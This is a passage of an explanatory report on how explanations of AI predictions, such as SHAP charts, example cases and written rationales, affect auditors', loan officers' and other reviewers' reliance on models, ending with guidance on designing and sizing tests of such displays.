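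If the account field typically has an error of 0.1, SHAP might attribute +0.9 to the user who made the entry, +0.9 to the account and −0.2 to the time of posting. These add up to 1.6, the difference between the typical error and this entry's error of 1.7. An auditor could infer that this user does not normally post to payroll, and ask why they did this time.

The contributions explain why an entry is unusual, not why it might be wrong. A legitimate one-off bonus could have a large reconstruction error, while a false entry repeated every month could have a small one because the network has learned it as normal. Müller and colleagues distinguish values that appear nowhere else in the ledger, which often indicate a mistake, from odd combinations of common values, which carry a higher risk of fraud.

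To test RESHAPE, researchers inserted artificial anomalies into a synthetic ledger and into real payments by the city of Philadelphia. Each anomaly in the comparison below had one value that appeared nowhere else, so a good explanation should rank the field containing that value near the top. A higher score means the explanations did this more often.

| Method | Synthetic ledger | City payments |
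|---|---|---|
| RESHAPE | 6.61 | 7.37 |
| LossSHAP | 5.25 | 6.21 |
| Fields in random order | 4.11 | 5.15 |
| A-SHAP | 2.94 | 3.41 |

A-SHAP did worse than a random order, but it did much better on a separate dataset of true-or-false values in which the researchers broke logical rules linking several fields. On that dataset, A-SHAP and RESHAPE always ranked a relevant field first. LossSHAP was slightly better than RESHAPE at ignoring a field that carried no information. RESHAPE was the best method overall. Müller and colleagues expect it to increase auditors' trust in complex models, but they did not test it with auditors.

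A list of fields can also fail to show why a transaction is suspicious. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) gives the example of money laundering, where a large transfer may be suspicious only because the recipient then splits it among many accounts. A SHAP chart for that transfer might highlight its value, as it would for a legitimate transfer by a wealthy customer. Ledger fraud that moves money through a series of accounts would pose the same problem.

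An explanation can instead give the auditor something to check. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026) describes a system that flags unusual financial statements. For one company, it listed five items that contributed to the flag, including short-term provisions, fixed assets and cash used in investing. The researchers then matched these items to critical remarks in past audit reports, including one about a company that had set nothing aside for a pending sales-tax bill. An auditor can check whether the flagged company has a similar bill, but a plausible remark from an old report could also lead the auditor to look for a problem that doesn't exist.

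### What nine auditors thought

None of the audit studies in this section randomly assigned auditors to see a model's prediction with or without a visual explanation. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere. *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation*, a review by Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko (2022), found limited research on how advanced analytic tools of any kind affect auditors' judgement.

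The closest study is *XAI in the Audit Domain* by Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick (2022), who showed explanations of an autoencoder to nine auditors, five of whom had no more than three years' experience. The autoencoder had examined 6,643 entries in a food company's domestic revenue account. The researchers used its results to train three other models: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a second neural network, which they explained with SHAP. The explanations therefore describe these three models, and apply to the autoencoder only if it gives weight to the same fields, which the researchers assumed.

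The auditors ranked 19 fields by how much each matters for finding suspicious entries, and the researchers compared their ranking with those from the three models. Each model put a different field first. When asked whether the models' rankings matched their experience, the auditors gave an average rating of 3 out of 7. The models ranked some technical fields highly, such as the transaction code, in which people find it hard to see patterns. The auditors said this gave them new insights, and that explanations were very important if they were to use such models in practice.

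The disagreement over rankings could mean that the models detected something the auditors overlook, or that the models gave weight to irrelevant details. The study doesn't show which, because it did not measure whether the auditors found more errors with the explanations. It also had no comparison group, and the auditors judged rankings for the whole account instead of deciding about particular entries. Like the finance leaders' survey answers, the auditors' wish for explanations is evidence of demand but not of better audits.

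The study also illustrates several of the practical obstacles that Gu, Duan and Vasarhelyi (2025) list in *Challenges for Leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Audit Procedures*. They name six:

- **Preparation of the data.** Explanations depend on how the software has encoded the ledger. In the food company's data, 25 fields became 357 columns, and the auditors noticed that some very common values came out as suspicious.
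- **Checking the explanation.** An auditor seldom has an independent record of what the model learned.
- **Differences between methods.** Three methods that each put a different field first leave the auditor with an awkward choice about which to document.
- **The limits of ranking inputs.** A ranking shows which fields mattered, but it may not reveal the relationship between transactions that made them suspicious.
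- **Auditors' attitudes.** The nine auditors wanted to set the priority of some fields themselves.
- **Computing time.** Müller and colleagues had to halve the number of reference entries for the city payments, because that data set had so many columns.

### Charts of evidence

Larger experiments have randomly assigned people to see different charts in an audit, but the charts showed evidence about the client rather than the reasons for a model's prediction. These experiments can show how a display affects an auditor's attention and judgement, although an auditor might react differently to a chart of feature contributions.

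In *Effects of data visualization choices on psychophysiological responses, judgment, and audit quality*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2022) studied business students and auditors from the Big Four, the largest accounting networks. They concluded that charts provoking a stronger mental or emotional response can help auditors recognise evidence against management's claims. The details are in an earlier version, *Psychophysiological Responses to Data Visualization*.

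In its first experiment, 74 students looked at a word cloud and a bar graph of employees' comments about their employer. The word cloud showed more frequent words in larger type, and the bar graph sorted comments into positive, negative and neutral. An eye tracker measured the students' pupils, which widen when people are more alert or emotionally affected. Relative to each student's average, pupils were 2.3% wider with the word cloud and 2.1% narrower with the bar graph.

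The students looked at both displays for about the same time and fixed their eyes on them about as often. But each display stayed on the screen for exactly 90 seconds, so students who needed more time to understand one of them could not take it. The earlier version therefore goes too far in concluding that a more stimulating chart need not slow auditors down.

The second experiment involved 120 auditors from two Big Four firms. Their imaginary client had recorded a $4 million bonus that it would earn only if few employees left one of its customers. A chart of the employees' comments suggested that morale was poor, which meant that many might leave. Half the auditors saw a word cloud and half saw a bar graph. The researchers also varied whether the comments came from social media posts that employees were believed to have written or from emails to the customer's management, which auditors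 can verify more easily.

The word cloud made auditors more cautious in some ways. Auditors who saw it budgeted an average of 139.9 hours for testing revenue, compared with 129.3 hours for those who saw the bar graph, and thought it more likely that total revenue was too high. The type of chart had no significant overall effect on how much of the bonus auditors wanted to remove from the accounts, although the abstract of the earlier version gives the impression that it did.

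Auditors who saw the word cloud proposed removing an average of $2.96 million when the comments came from emails and $1.97 million when they came from social media. The source of the comments made no significant difference for auditors who saw the bar graph. Rose and colleagues suggest that a more stimulating chart makes auditors think harder about the evidence, including where it came from.

Extra attention to the source would be useful, because people otherwise tend to treat a neat chart as equally sound whatever data it contains. The evidence for this benefit is modest, however. The test of whether the source mattered more with the word cloud gave a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The source did not significantly affect the hours auditors budgeted, whichever chart they saw.

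The displays also differed in content. The word cloud contained the employees' own emotional words, while the bar graph only counted types of comment, so the auditors may have responded to the words themselves. In every version of the case, the comments contradicted management, so a chart that made auditors suspicious of all clients would have looked just as successful. Measuring accuracy would also have required cases in which the client had recorded the right amount.

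Charts seem to have been more reassuring in an experiment with accounting students. Sihombing, Narsa and Harymawan (2023), in *Big data analytics and auditor judgment*, gave 109 students the results of a data analysis either as visuals or as text. Those who saw the visuals relied on the results more and rated the risk of the audit lower. Whether this was an improvement depends on how risky the audit really was.

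The effect of a chart also depends on what it makes easy to see. In a University of South Florida dissertation, *The Use of Data Analytic Visualizations to Inform the Audit Risk Assessment*, Baaske (2021) studied auditors who could rearrange the charts in an analytics tool. Those who started with a chart that suited the data badly tended to keep it, and as a result they identified fewer anomalies and rated the client as less risky. This experiment comes closer to testing accuracy than the other two because it measured whether participants found the anomalies in the data.

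Baaske also tested a documentation prompt meant to get auditors looking for anomalies. With it, they spent more time on the charts and found and recorded more high-risk items. The duty to document is usually a reason for wanting an explanation, but here documentation also helped auditors use the charts better. An auditor who sees a default list of feature contributions could similarly settle for the first view, although the experiment did not test this.

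### Hidden calculations

Holmstrom tested whether auditors rely less on an estimate when they cannot see how a tool calculated it. The participants were 161 auditors from two Big Four firms, all but one of them seniors, who typically run the day-to-day work of an audit. They assessed a client's provision for warranty claims using an independent expectation much higher than management's figure.

Some auditors read that a predictive model in a data analytics tool had produced the expectation, and saw only its inputs and result. The others read that the expectation came from a calculation in Excel, and saw the full calculation. Both groups saw the same inputs and dollar amount. Holmstrom also had half the auditors choose which product characteristics to include, to give them a sense of ownership, and told the rest that their team had already chosen them.

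The auditors then rated, on an 11-point scale, how likely management's figure was to contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. Because the expectation contradicted management's figure, a higher rating implied that the auditors relied more on the expectation. The table gives the average ratings.

| Auditors | Full calculation in Excel | Inputs and result only |
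|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.44 | 5.46 |
| Familiar with warranties, chose an input | 5.35 | 5.38 |
| Familiar with warranties, did not choose | 5.69 | 4.08 |
| Less familiar, chose an input | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Less familiar, did not choose | 5.46 | 6.48 |

Hiding the calculation made no difference overall. The results are compatible with a true effect of up to about three quarters of a point in either direction, so a large general aversion to opaque methods is unlikely, at least in this setting. But auditors who saw only the inputs and result said they understood the expectation less well.

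The drop Holmstrom predicted appeared only among auditors who were familiar with warranty provisions and had not chosen an input. Their average rating was 1.6 points lower when they could not see the calculation. Those who had chosen an input relied on the expectation about equally either way. A possible reason is that experienced auditors know enough to question an unexplained figure but are more willing to accept one they helped produce.

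This result is quite tentative because Holmstrom divided the auditors by experience after finding no effect in the whole group, and only 12 people were in the cell with the low rating. The test of whether experience changed the pattern was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.085). Holmstrom also measured experience by the auditors' own ratings of how well they knew warranty provisions.

Among less familiar auditors who had not chosen an input, hiding the calculation raised the average rating by about one point, though chance could easily account for this. Holmstrom suggests that people who do not know what to question may rely blindly on an opaque tool. If both patterns are real, a firm that looked only at the overall average would miss them because they roughly cancel out.

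The experiment also does not isolate the effect of explanations. The auditors who saw the full calculation had it in Excel, and their familiarity with that tool could explain any difference between the groups. A visible calculation is also more complete than a SHAP chart, because an auditor can follow every step. The case did not reveal the true cost of the warranty claims, so auditors who relied more on the expectation were not necessarily more accurate.

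### Advice from an AI system or a specialist

Auditors may also discount a figure because of its source. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments to management's estimates when the contradicting evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The difference was greater when management had used relatively objective inputs.

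An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which 170 senior auditors examined how much a bank had set aside for bad loans. Their own firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million because it had valued the property securing the loans too highly. The evidence was identical whether it came from a specialist or AI, and the researchers described both sources as equally reliable.

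The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property. In the structured version, the bank applied market data uniformly, while in the less structured version, loan officers and analysts used their judgement. The table gives the average adjustment that auditors proposed, in millions of dollars.

| Bank's method | Evidence from a human specialist | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 19.8 | 11.2 |
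| Less structured | 22.1 | 19.9 |

When the bank's method was structured, auditors proposed adjustments about 43% smaller if the evidence contradicting the bank came from AI than if it came from the other source. When the bank relied on its staff's judgement, the source made no significant difference. Auditors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when its method was structured, regardless of which source contradicted it, but this opinion reduced their proposed adjustments mainly when the contradicting evidence came from AI.

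Accuracy is easier to judge here than in the warranty experiment, even though the case had no single correct figure. The auditors' firm had considered three property price indices, while the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values. Auditors who made a smaller adjustment because the bank's method seemed rigorous therefore trusted it too much.

The researchers excluded 29 auditors who misidentified the source of the evidence or the bank's method. When these auditors were included, the bank's method no longer made a statistically significant difference to the effect of the AI source. Only 4% of the remaining auditors had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors who now use it every day might respond differently.

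The auditors did not see an explanation of how the AI reached its figure, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation would have made them take the evidence more seriously. A chart might have helped by showing that the AI had used a price index the bank left out. It might also have made little difference if the auditors were reacting to the word "AI".

A tool's reputation can also make auditors more willing to agree with their superiors. Koreff and Perreault (2022), in *Is sophistication always better?*, tested this with a case about goodwill, the amount a company pays for a business above the value of its identifiable assets. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports that 84 auditors judged whether management's valuation of a business unit was reasonable. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the case that implied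 the valuation was too high.

Researchers told some auditors that the partner in charge thought previous audits had been too sceptical, and told others that the partner thought those audits had not been sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors who believed their tool was more sophisticated gave more weight to evidence that supported the partner's preference. This did not happen when auditors believed the same tool was less sophisticated.

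Koreff and Perreault found that the tool's reputation affected how auditors expected their supervisor to evaluate them. An auditor may feel safer agreeing with the partner when an impressive tool seems to support the conclusion. In this case, the valuation contained errors, so agreeing was a mistake. A firm that promotes its explanation charts as advanced technology could encourage the same mistake, even if the charts are accurate.

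## Changing the display and testing whether it helps

Baaske's documentation prompt helped auditors find more anomalies by changing what they did with the charts. Designers have tried other ways to get reviewers to check a model instead of agreeing with it, such as changing when its prediction appears or what is shown with it. These changes help only if reviewers override more wrong predictions without rejecting too many right ones. Most tests so far have been done outside finance.

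### Deciding before seeing the prediction

A loan officer who sees a prediction of default may read the file looking for reasons to refuse the loan. If the software requires the officer to enter a decision before it shows the prediction, the officer has to judge the file independently, and any disagreement with the model marks a case that needs a second look.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this idea with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in meals. One version of the software asked for a decision before it showed the AI's advice, another showed the advice only on request, and a third made people wait for it. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a firm that chose a design by user ratings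 would probably have rejected the most effective ones.

Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and others had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer than the others, but deciding first might slow down a fraud analyst, because seeing the score first seems to save some of the work.

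If a model is right 85% of the time and reviewers accept one percentage point fewer of its correct predictions, they must catch nearly six percentage points more of its errors to maintain the same accuracy (0.85 / 0.15). Accuracy could therefore easily fall if reviewers become more reluctant to agree with the model in general.

Adding a chart after the first decision may not solve this problem. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people answered alone before seeing the AI's advice. Explanations based on feature contributions made people more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but did not significantly change how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

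A more radical version leaves out the recommendation and shows only evidence for and against each option. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found that this approach did not significantly improve decisions and that people made limited use of the evidence. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people judging house prices used the evidence more often when they could test their own guess than when they saw a recommendation. This is a reasonable first step, but it does not mean that they judged prices more accurately.

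### Explanations on request

Putting the chart behind a button saves time on easy cases. The SHAP chart slowed the fraud analysts by about ten seconds per payment, not counting the penalty for escalations. If they had opened it for only a quarter of payments, the average delay would have been about 2.5 seconds.

However, this design relies on reviewers knowing when they need help. Someone who wrongly feels sure of a prediction has little reason to open the chart. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research suggesting that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. In the experiments, explanations could reduce overreliance when they were easy to understand, and people used them more when accuracy paid more. Clicking a button takes little effort, but a busy reviewer may still skip it.

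People may also prefer not to know what an explanation would reveal. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied people making lending decisions with an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these seemed purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden.

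The AI's recommendations in this experiment were the most profitable, so overriding it did not necessarily correct a mistake. *To Trust or to Think* is still the best evidence that explanations on request reduce overreliance, but its main result combines this design with two others. Chan's findings do suggest that a bank should not leave the chart optional if it pays loan officers by loan performance and expects them to look for discrimination. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when the explanations would have made their decisions more accurate.

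### Similar past cases

A display of similar past cases could give a loan officer evidence that is missing from a list of contributions. Suppose the model predicts that an applicant will default, but four of the five most similar past borrowers repaid. The officer can compare those borrowers' files with the applicant's and look for a reason to accept or reject the prediction.

Casolin and colleagues tested explanations based on features, examples or both in an experiment with 274 people. None improved any form of reliance compared with advice without an explanation. Displays with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. Spitzer and colleagues' bird photographs similarly misled experts. However, Casolin and colleagues also cite an image-classification study in which examples helped people identify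 wrong advice.

In lending, a bank knows the outcomes only of loans it made, so the past cases leave out everyone it refused. Five cases are also a very small sample. If 30% of similar borrowers default, there is a 17% chance (0.7 to the fifth power) that all five on the screen repaid. An officer might take this as strong evidence against the model when it is mostly luck. Reading five old files also takes much longer than reading a bar chart, which could make the display too slow for a fraud queue.

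Showing predicted outcomes, such as the expected profit from each option, is quicker but riskier. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) tested this in a pilot study of peer-to-peer lending. People followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% with feature contributions and 70.9% with predicted outcomes. In every group, they followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones. Unlike the outcomes of past loans, which are facts, predicted profits share the model's errors, yet they can look like independent evidence.

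### Adding text to a chart

Text can explain a chart to people who would misread it, and in Truss and colleagues' experiment it raised stated trust. It can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. The best test of both possibilities is a medical study, *Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), which asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge an AI's findings on chest X-rays.

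Each participant saw 80 X-rays, and the AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, for each one. Twenty suggestions came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained, because an explanation can describe an X-ray accurately even when the AI's suggestion is wrong.

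Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but this average concealed differences between right and wrong suggestions:

- When the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text with a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map.
- When the AI was wrong but the text contained a lot of correct information, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation.
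- When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people who saw only text were 5.7 points more accurate than those who saw both, and 6.6 points more accurate than those who saw only a heat map.

Text alone seems to have made people more likely to agree with the AI, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. They agreed 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other three conditions. Adding a heat map to the text reduced this overreliance.

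For a firm that already has a chart, the effect of adding text is more relevant. Judging from the differences above, adding text to a heat map in the X-ray study changed accuracy by only about one point when the AI was wrong. When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, people were 4.5 points more accurate with both than with the heat map alone. That is encouraging, but a reviewer cannot ensure that bad advice comes with a bad explanation.

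Explanations added a modest amount of time. People took an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, so adding text to a heat map took 3.5 seconds longer.

Participants liked text alone best, although they did worse with it than with either display that had a heat map when the AI was wrong. They also thought the AI was less accurate with heat maps than with text, even though all four versions used the same model.

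Text beside a SHAP chart may not work in the same way. The heat map marked a place on the X-ray that people could compare with the written description, but text about a SHAP chart often only repeats the contributions in words. If the text and chart agree because they come from the same calculation, their agreement is not evidence that the prediction is right.

### Recommendations with and without a narrative

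Written explanations also did badly in a task closer to choosing investments. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research in which AI recommendations improved decisions when given without an explanation, but not when given with a written narrative.

The report is based on a paper with several versions, the first of which is Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025). In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. They worked without help, with the language model GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, or with both that recommendation and a written rationale.

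In that first version, the rationale didn't affect how often people followed GPT-4's recommendations to pass an entry or to reject it on objective grounds. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

The researchers' conclusion about quality became more negative between versions. The conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), states in its abstract that both kinds of AI help improved screening compared with no help, and that narratives added no further improvement. In the 2026 version that Wright quotes, only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. This does not prove that narratives led to worse decisions than unexplained recommendations, because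 one effect can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the difference between them is small.

The narratives did change which mistakes people made. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the research, people with narratives passed fewer weak entries but rejected many more that a panel of four experts would have passed. They were more likely to follow GPT-4's advice to reject, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that this caution could be useful in fraud detection, where missing a bad case is often worse than stopping a good one.

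The benchmark was the panel's opinion, since nobody knew which entries would succeed. The narratives were neither visual explanations nor records of how GPT-4 reached its recommendation, so the experiment is more relevant to generated summaries, like those OCBC's analysts read, than to a SHAP chart.

According to Okoone, the researchers propose showing reasons for and against an entry and inviting people to disagree. Kornowicz's result is a reason to test this approach before relying on it.

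### Designing for scepticism

Most research on visual explanations has aimed to increase trust. In *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), Marai, Baaden and colleagues argued that visualisation should also help people who already trust a model too much. Their article is a research agenda that, by their own description, poses questions without yet answering them. It reports no test of whether displays designed to encourage scepticism improve decisions.

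They argue that people who trust a model nearly blindly will not explore an interactive chart, so warnings need to appear without a click. This is an objection to showing explanations only on request. Their evidence is mainly their own experience with medical software. One system predicted how cancer patients would respond to treatment and included a gallery of similar patients. People who had helped build the system liked the gallery, but wider audiences did not use it.

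The agenda suggests showing examples of a model's past failures, how uncertain a prediction is, and whether performance has declined since the model went into use. One existing design shows a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon depending on how much data the model had on similar patients. It also shows a second prediction, based on the most similar patients, next to the main one to make doctors pause when the two differ.

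A lender could easily copy the idea. If a model's training data included only 12 self-employed applicants under 25, the lender could put that number in a note beside the prediction. The number, which a SHAP chart usually does not show, would give the loan officer a specific reason to doubt the prediction. But if the warning appeared on too many applications, officers would probably learn to ignore it. Marai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get people's attention without disrupting their work.

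### Testing a display on real cases

A firm does not have to guess how these results apply to its own staff, because it can run its own experiment. A useful one has four main features:

- **Real cases at the real error rate.** The firm uses past cases with known outcomes, drawn from those that reviewers normally see. If the model is wrong on 15% of that queue, it should be wrong on about 15% of the test.
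- **Random assignment.** Chance decides which cases and reviewers get which display. If each reviewer uses several displays, their order should vary too, as it did in the X-ray study.
- **A score-only condition.** Some reviewers see the prediction without the explanation.
- **Known model errors.** The firm identifies the wrong predictions beforehand and counts how many the reviewers override, separately from how many right predictions they accept.

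The model's real error rate matters in a test because people may check more carefully when they expect mistakes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI systems gets harder and more expensive as the systems become more reliable. A test in which half the predictions are wrong could therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they are at work.

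A bank can use past loans to test whether officers catch bad loans that the model would approve, but usually not whether they approve good applicants whom the model would refuse, because most of those applicants never got a loan and so have no repayment record. Loans that officers approved against the model's advice could fill some of the gap, but those applicants probably had something else in their favour, so they may not be typical of the people the model would refuse.

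The test should also use the reviewers' real task. Researchers sometimes ask people to predict what a model will do instead, as Chromik and colleagues did with their lending model, because this is easier to score. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns that results from these substitute tasks, and people's ratings of an explanation, may not predict how well people make decisions.

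A firm can test whether the chart's content matters by adding a placebo explanation. It can weight each mistake by its cost, as the fraud researchers did with Percent Dollar Regret. It should also measure how long reviews take, because a small gain in accuracy may not be worth the extra staff that slower reviews would require.

### Checking with an algorithm first

Experiments with professionals are expensive, so a firm may want to discard weak explanations beforehand. In 2022, Valerie Chen and others proposed testing explanations on simulated users. One algorithm learns to predict the true outcome from the same information the reviewer gets, including the explanation. A second algorithm learns without the explanation. If the first predicts no better than the second, the explanation may add no information that a reviewer could use.

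Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies*, applied the method to payments from the second fraud experiment. For each type of explanation, they trained a random forest on 1,000 payments and tested it on 500. They also left out the payment details and gave the random forest only the fraud score and the six contributions in the explanation. The table gives the Percent Dollar Regret, where lower is better.

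| Explanation | With payment details | Without payment details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | not tested |
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 15.2% |

None of the explanations was significantly better than no explanation, which matches the result for the human analysts. Martin and colleagues see this as early evidence that simulations can help firms choose what to test on people. The second column suggests that a TreeInterpreter explanation could replace the full payment details with little loss of information, but only an experiment could show whether analysts would work well without those details.

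The agreement between the simulation and the analysts is weaker evidence than it seems. With 500 test payments, the simulation's estimates were imprecise. For the version without an explanation, the 90% confidence interval ran from 4.7% to 12.7%, so the test could have missed a useful improvement. The comparison also included no explanation known to help, so it cannot show that the method would detect one.

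The algorithms also did not behave much like analysts. Their outputs predicted the analysts' decisions on individual payments only moderately well, and no better than the original fraud score did. An algorithm processes every input, while a person may overlook a useful number or find a misleading one persuasive. A person can also combine an explanation with knowledge the algorithm lacks, such as knowledge of a recent scam. A simulation can therefore help a firm decide which displays to try first, but it cannot measure overreliance.

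### How many cases a test needs

Most tests of error detection need far more cases than firms might expect, because only the model's wrong predictions count. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of wrong predictions needed in each is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*o*₁(1 − *o*₁) + *o*₂(1 − *o*₂)] / (*o*₂ − *o*₁)²

*o*₁ is the share of wrong predictions that reviewers override with the score alone, and *o*₂ is the share they override with the new display. The 1.96 sets the threshold for statistical significance at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

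If the display raises error detection from 40% to 50%, the bracketed term is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 and the squared difference is 0.01. The firm therefore needs about 385 wrong predictions per condition. If the model errs on 15% of cases, that requires 385 / 0.15, or about 2,600 cases per condition.

| Rise in error detection | Wrong predictions per condition | Cases per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 45% | 1,531 | 10,200 |
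| 40% to 50% | 385 | 2,600 |
| 40% to 60% | 95 | 630 |

The fraud analysts averaged 38 seconds per payment with the score alone and no escalation penalty. At that rate, 2,600 cases would take about 27 hours. If a loan file takes 20 minutes, the same number would take nearly 870 hours, so a lender might have to settle for detecting only large effects.

A test of this size could still miss a loss that outweighs the gain. When the model is right 85% of the time, raising the share of its errors that reviewers catch by ten percentage points adds 1.5 points to overall accuracy. If the share of correct predictions that reviewers accept also falls from 90% to 88.2%, the gain disappears. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 4,700 correct predictions per condition, but 2,600 cases include only about 2,200.

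These figures also assume that every decision is independent. But some reviewers catch more errors than others, so 20 decisions by one person provide less information than one decision by each of 20 people. When each reviewer uses only one display, the usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of wrong predictions each reviewer sees and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's decisions are.

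If each reviewer sees 20 wrong predictions and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the firm needs about 750 wrong predictions per condition. That requires 5,000 cases and 38 reviewers. The firm could use fewer reviewers by giving each one more cases, but at this value of ρ it needs at least 20 reviewers per condition to reach the required precision, however many cases they judge.

A smaller team can have every reviewer use both displays on different cases, in random order. Comparing each person's results across the two displays removes much of the problem, although the results may not apply to other staff. If several people judge the same cases, those decisions are related too, because some errors are easier to spot than others. Kayser and colleagues allowed for differences between participants and between X-rays in their analysis, and used pilot studies and simulations to choose their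 sample size. A firm could likewise run a pilot of a few hundred cases to get a rough estimate of its own error detection rate before committing to thousands.
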